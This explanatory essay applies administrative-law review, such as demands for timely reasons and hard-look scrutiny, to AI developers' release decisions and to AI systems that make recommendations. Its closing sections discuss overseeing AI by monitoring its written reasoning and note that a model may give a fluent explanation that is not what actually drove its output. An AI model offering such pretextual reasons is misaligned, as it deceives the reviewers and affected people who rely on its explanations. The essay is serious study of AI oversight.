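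A developer that judges a catastrophe unlikely may never learn whether it was right, whereas forecasters in a tournament soon do. Reviewers therefore have to examine the developer's reasoning, but they could also ask it for predictions that can be checked soon, such as how many users will defeat a safeguard in its first three months, and compare them with the results.

These experiments involved individuals with little at stake, so they may not predict how a company behaves when a release is worth billions. They do suggest that it is a mistake to ask for a justification after managers have set the launch date, or to have it addressed to an internal reviewer known to favour release.

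### Where the comparison with AI developers is weak

Courts are slow. The insurers waited about twenty months for the airbag judgment, and the greenhouse gas petitioners more than seven years for theirs. A developer may withdraw a model before a court sees the test results.

But developers reuse their safety policies and test methods. If a court or regulator ruled that testing a model without tools could not justify releasing it with tools, the ruling would apply to later models even if it came too late for the first. Judges can also act quickly, as Lin did when she temporarily blocked the Pentagon's designation within weeks of Anthropic's lawsuit. She had a four-page memo to assess, though, and a dispute over hundreds of pages of test results would take longer. Fast review of individual releases would therefore need a specialist body.

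Speed would not be enough if a release did immediate and permanent harm. Vacatur can't bring back people who have died, or retrieve every copy of a model's weights (the numbers needed to run it) once the developer has published them.

The best answer is to require developers to give their reasons before release and to address reversibility in them. A developer would have to say who can download the model, how quickly it can cut off access, and why a smaller initial release would not be enough. The virginiamycin ruling offers some support, since the judges accepted earlier action against a harm that is hard to reverse. Review before release would also delay access for people who would benefit from a safe model.

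Courts reject an agency's post hoc reasons because Congress gave the decision to the agency. AI developers are private companies, and nobody has delegated a public power to them, so a court might see no reason to ignore a good safety argument just because the company thought of it after the release.

A better reason to insist on early explanations from companies is that people tend to defend decisions they have already made. A regulator could still consider a late argument when deciding whether to withdraw a model, since withdrawing a safe model because of a poor report would be foolish. It could separately penalise the developer for releasing the model without that argument.

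The hardest problem is the lack of a legal safety standard. Without one, a developer can say that a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster is acceptable, and a reviewer who disagrees cannot say that the developer applied the wrong test.

Even then, reviewers could check whether a developer met its own published threshold, whether it explained any change to that threshold, and whether it ignored a cheap safeguard that would have reduced the risk. These checks don't require agreement on an acceptable level of risk, but a developer with a lenient threshold could pass them all. Only a legislature can fix that, and it could begin with words as general as "unreasonable risk", the standard New York dropped. American courts have worked with comparably vague phrases for decades, and agencies have gradually made them more precise.

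### Hard-look review of AI systems

Some scholars want to apply these ideas to AI systems that make or inform decisions. In *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, Caputo (2025) points out that courts and legislatures oversee agencies that know more than they do and may pursue different goals. They do so partly by limiting what they delegate and by requiring reasons and fair procedures. He thinks people could supervise a highly capable AI system in a similar way.

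In one of Caputo's examples, an AI system proposes the capability level at which a company must run fuller safety tests. People would give the system clear instructions and require an explanation, and an accountable person might still have to approve the result. He would reserve some decisions for people or for AI under close human direction, perhaps including the most critical risk thresholds and the use of autonomous AI in war. He is hopeful that researchers could verify a model's reasons better than courts can verify an official's, by studying its internal workings or monitoring the reasoning it writes out before answering.

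Arvind Salem is more doubtful. In The Regulatory Review's *AI as “Arbitrary” Intelligence*, he points out that a model's explanation may not be what led to its output, and compares this to pretext. An algorithm in Arkansas reduced an amputee's home care because the patient had no "foot problems", a reason that at least made the error easy to see. A more fluent system might have produced a plausible explanation for the same mistake. Courts also have to guess at officials' motives, but Salem notes that oaths, whistleblower protection and freedom-of-information laws encourage officials to be honest, and none of these works on a model.

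People decide whether to release an AI system, so a reviewer of that decision can question them, read their messages and penalise them for lying. When reviewing the system's own recommendations, a reviewer can instead run the same case again with one fact changed. If the stated reason is a patient's medical need but the recommendation changes with the patient's postcode, the reviewer has good evidence that the explanation is incomplete. No court could have rerun Ross's decision without the Justice Department's letter to see whether he would still have wanted the citizenship question.
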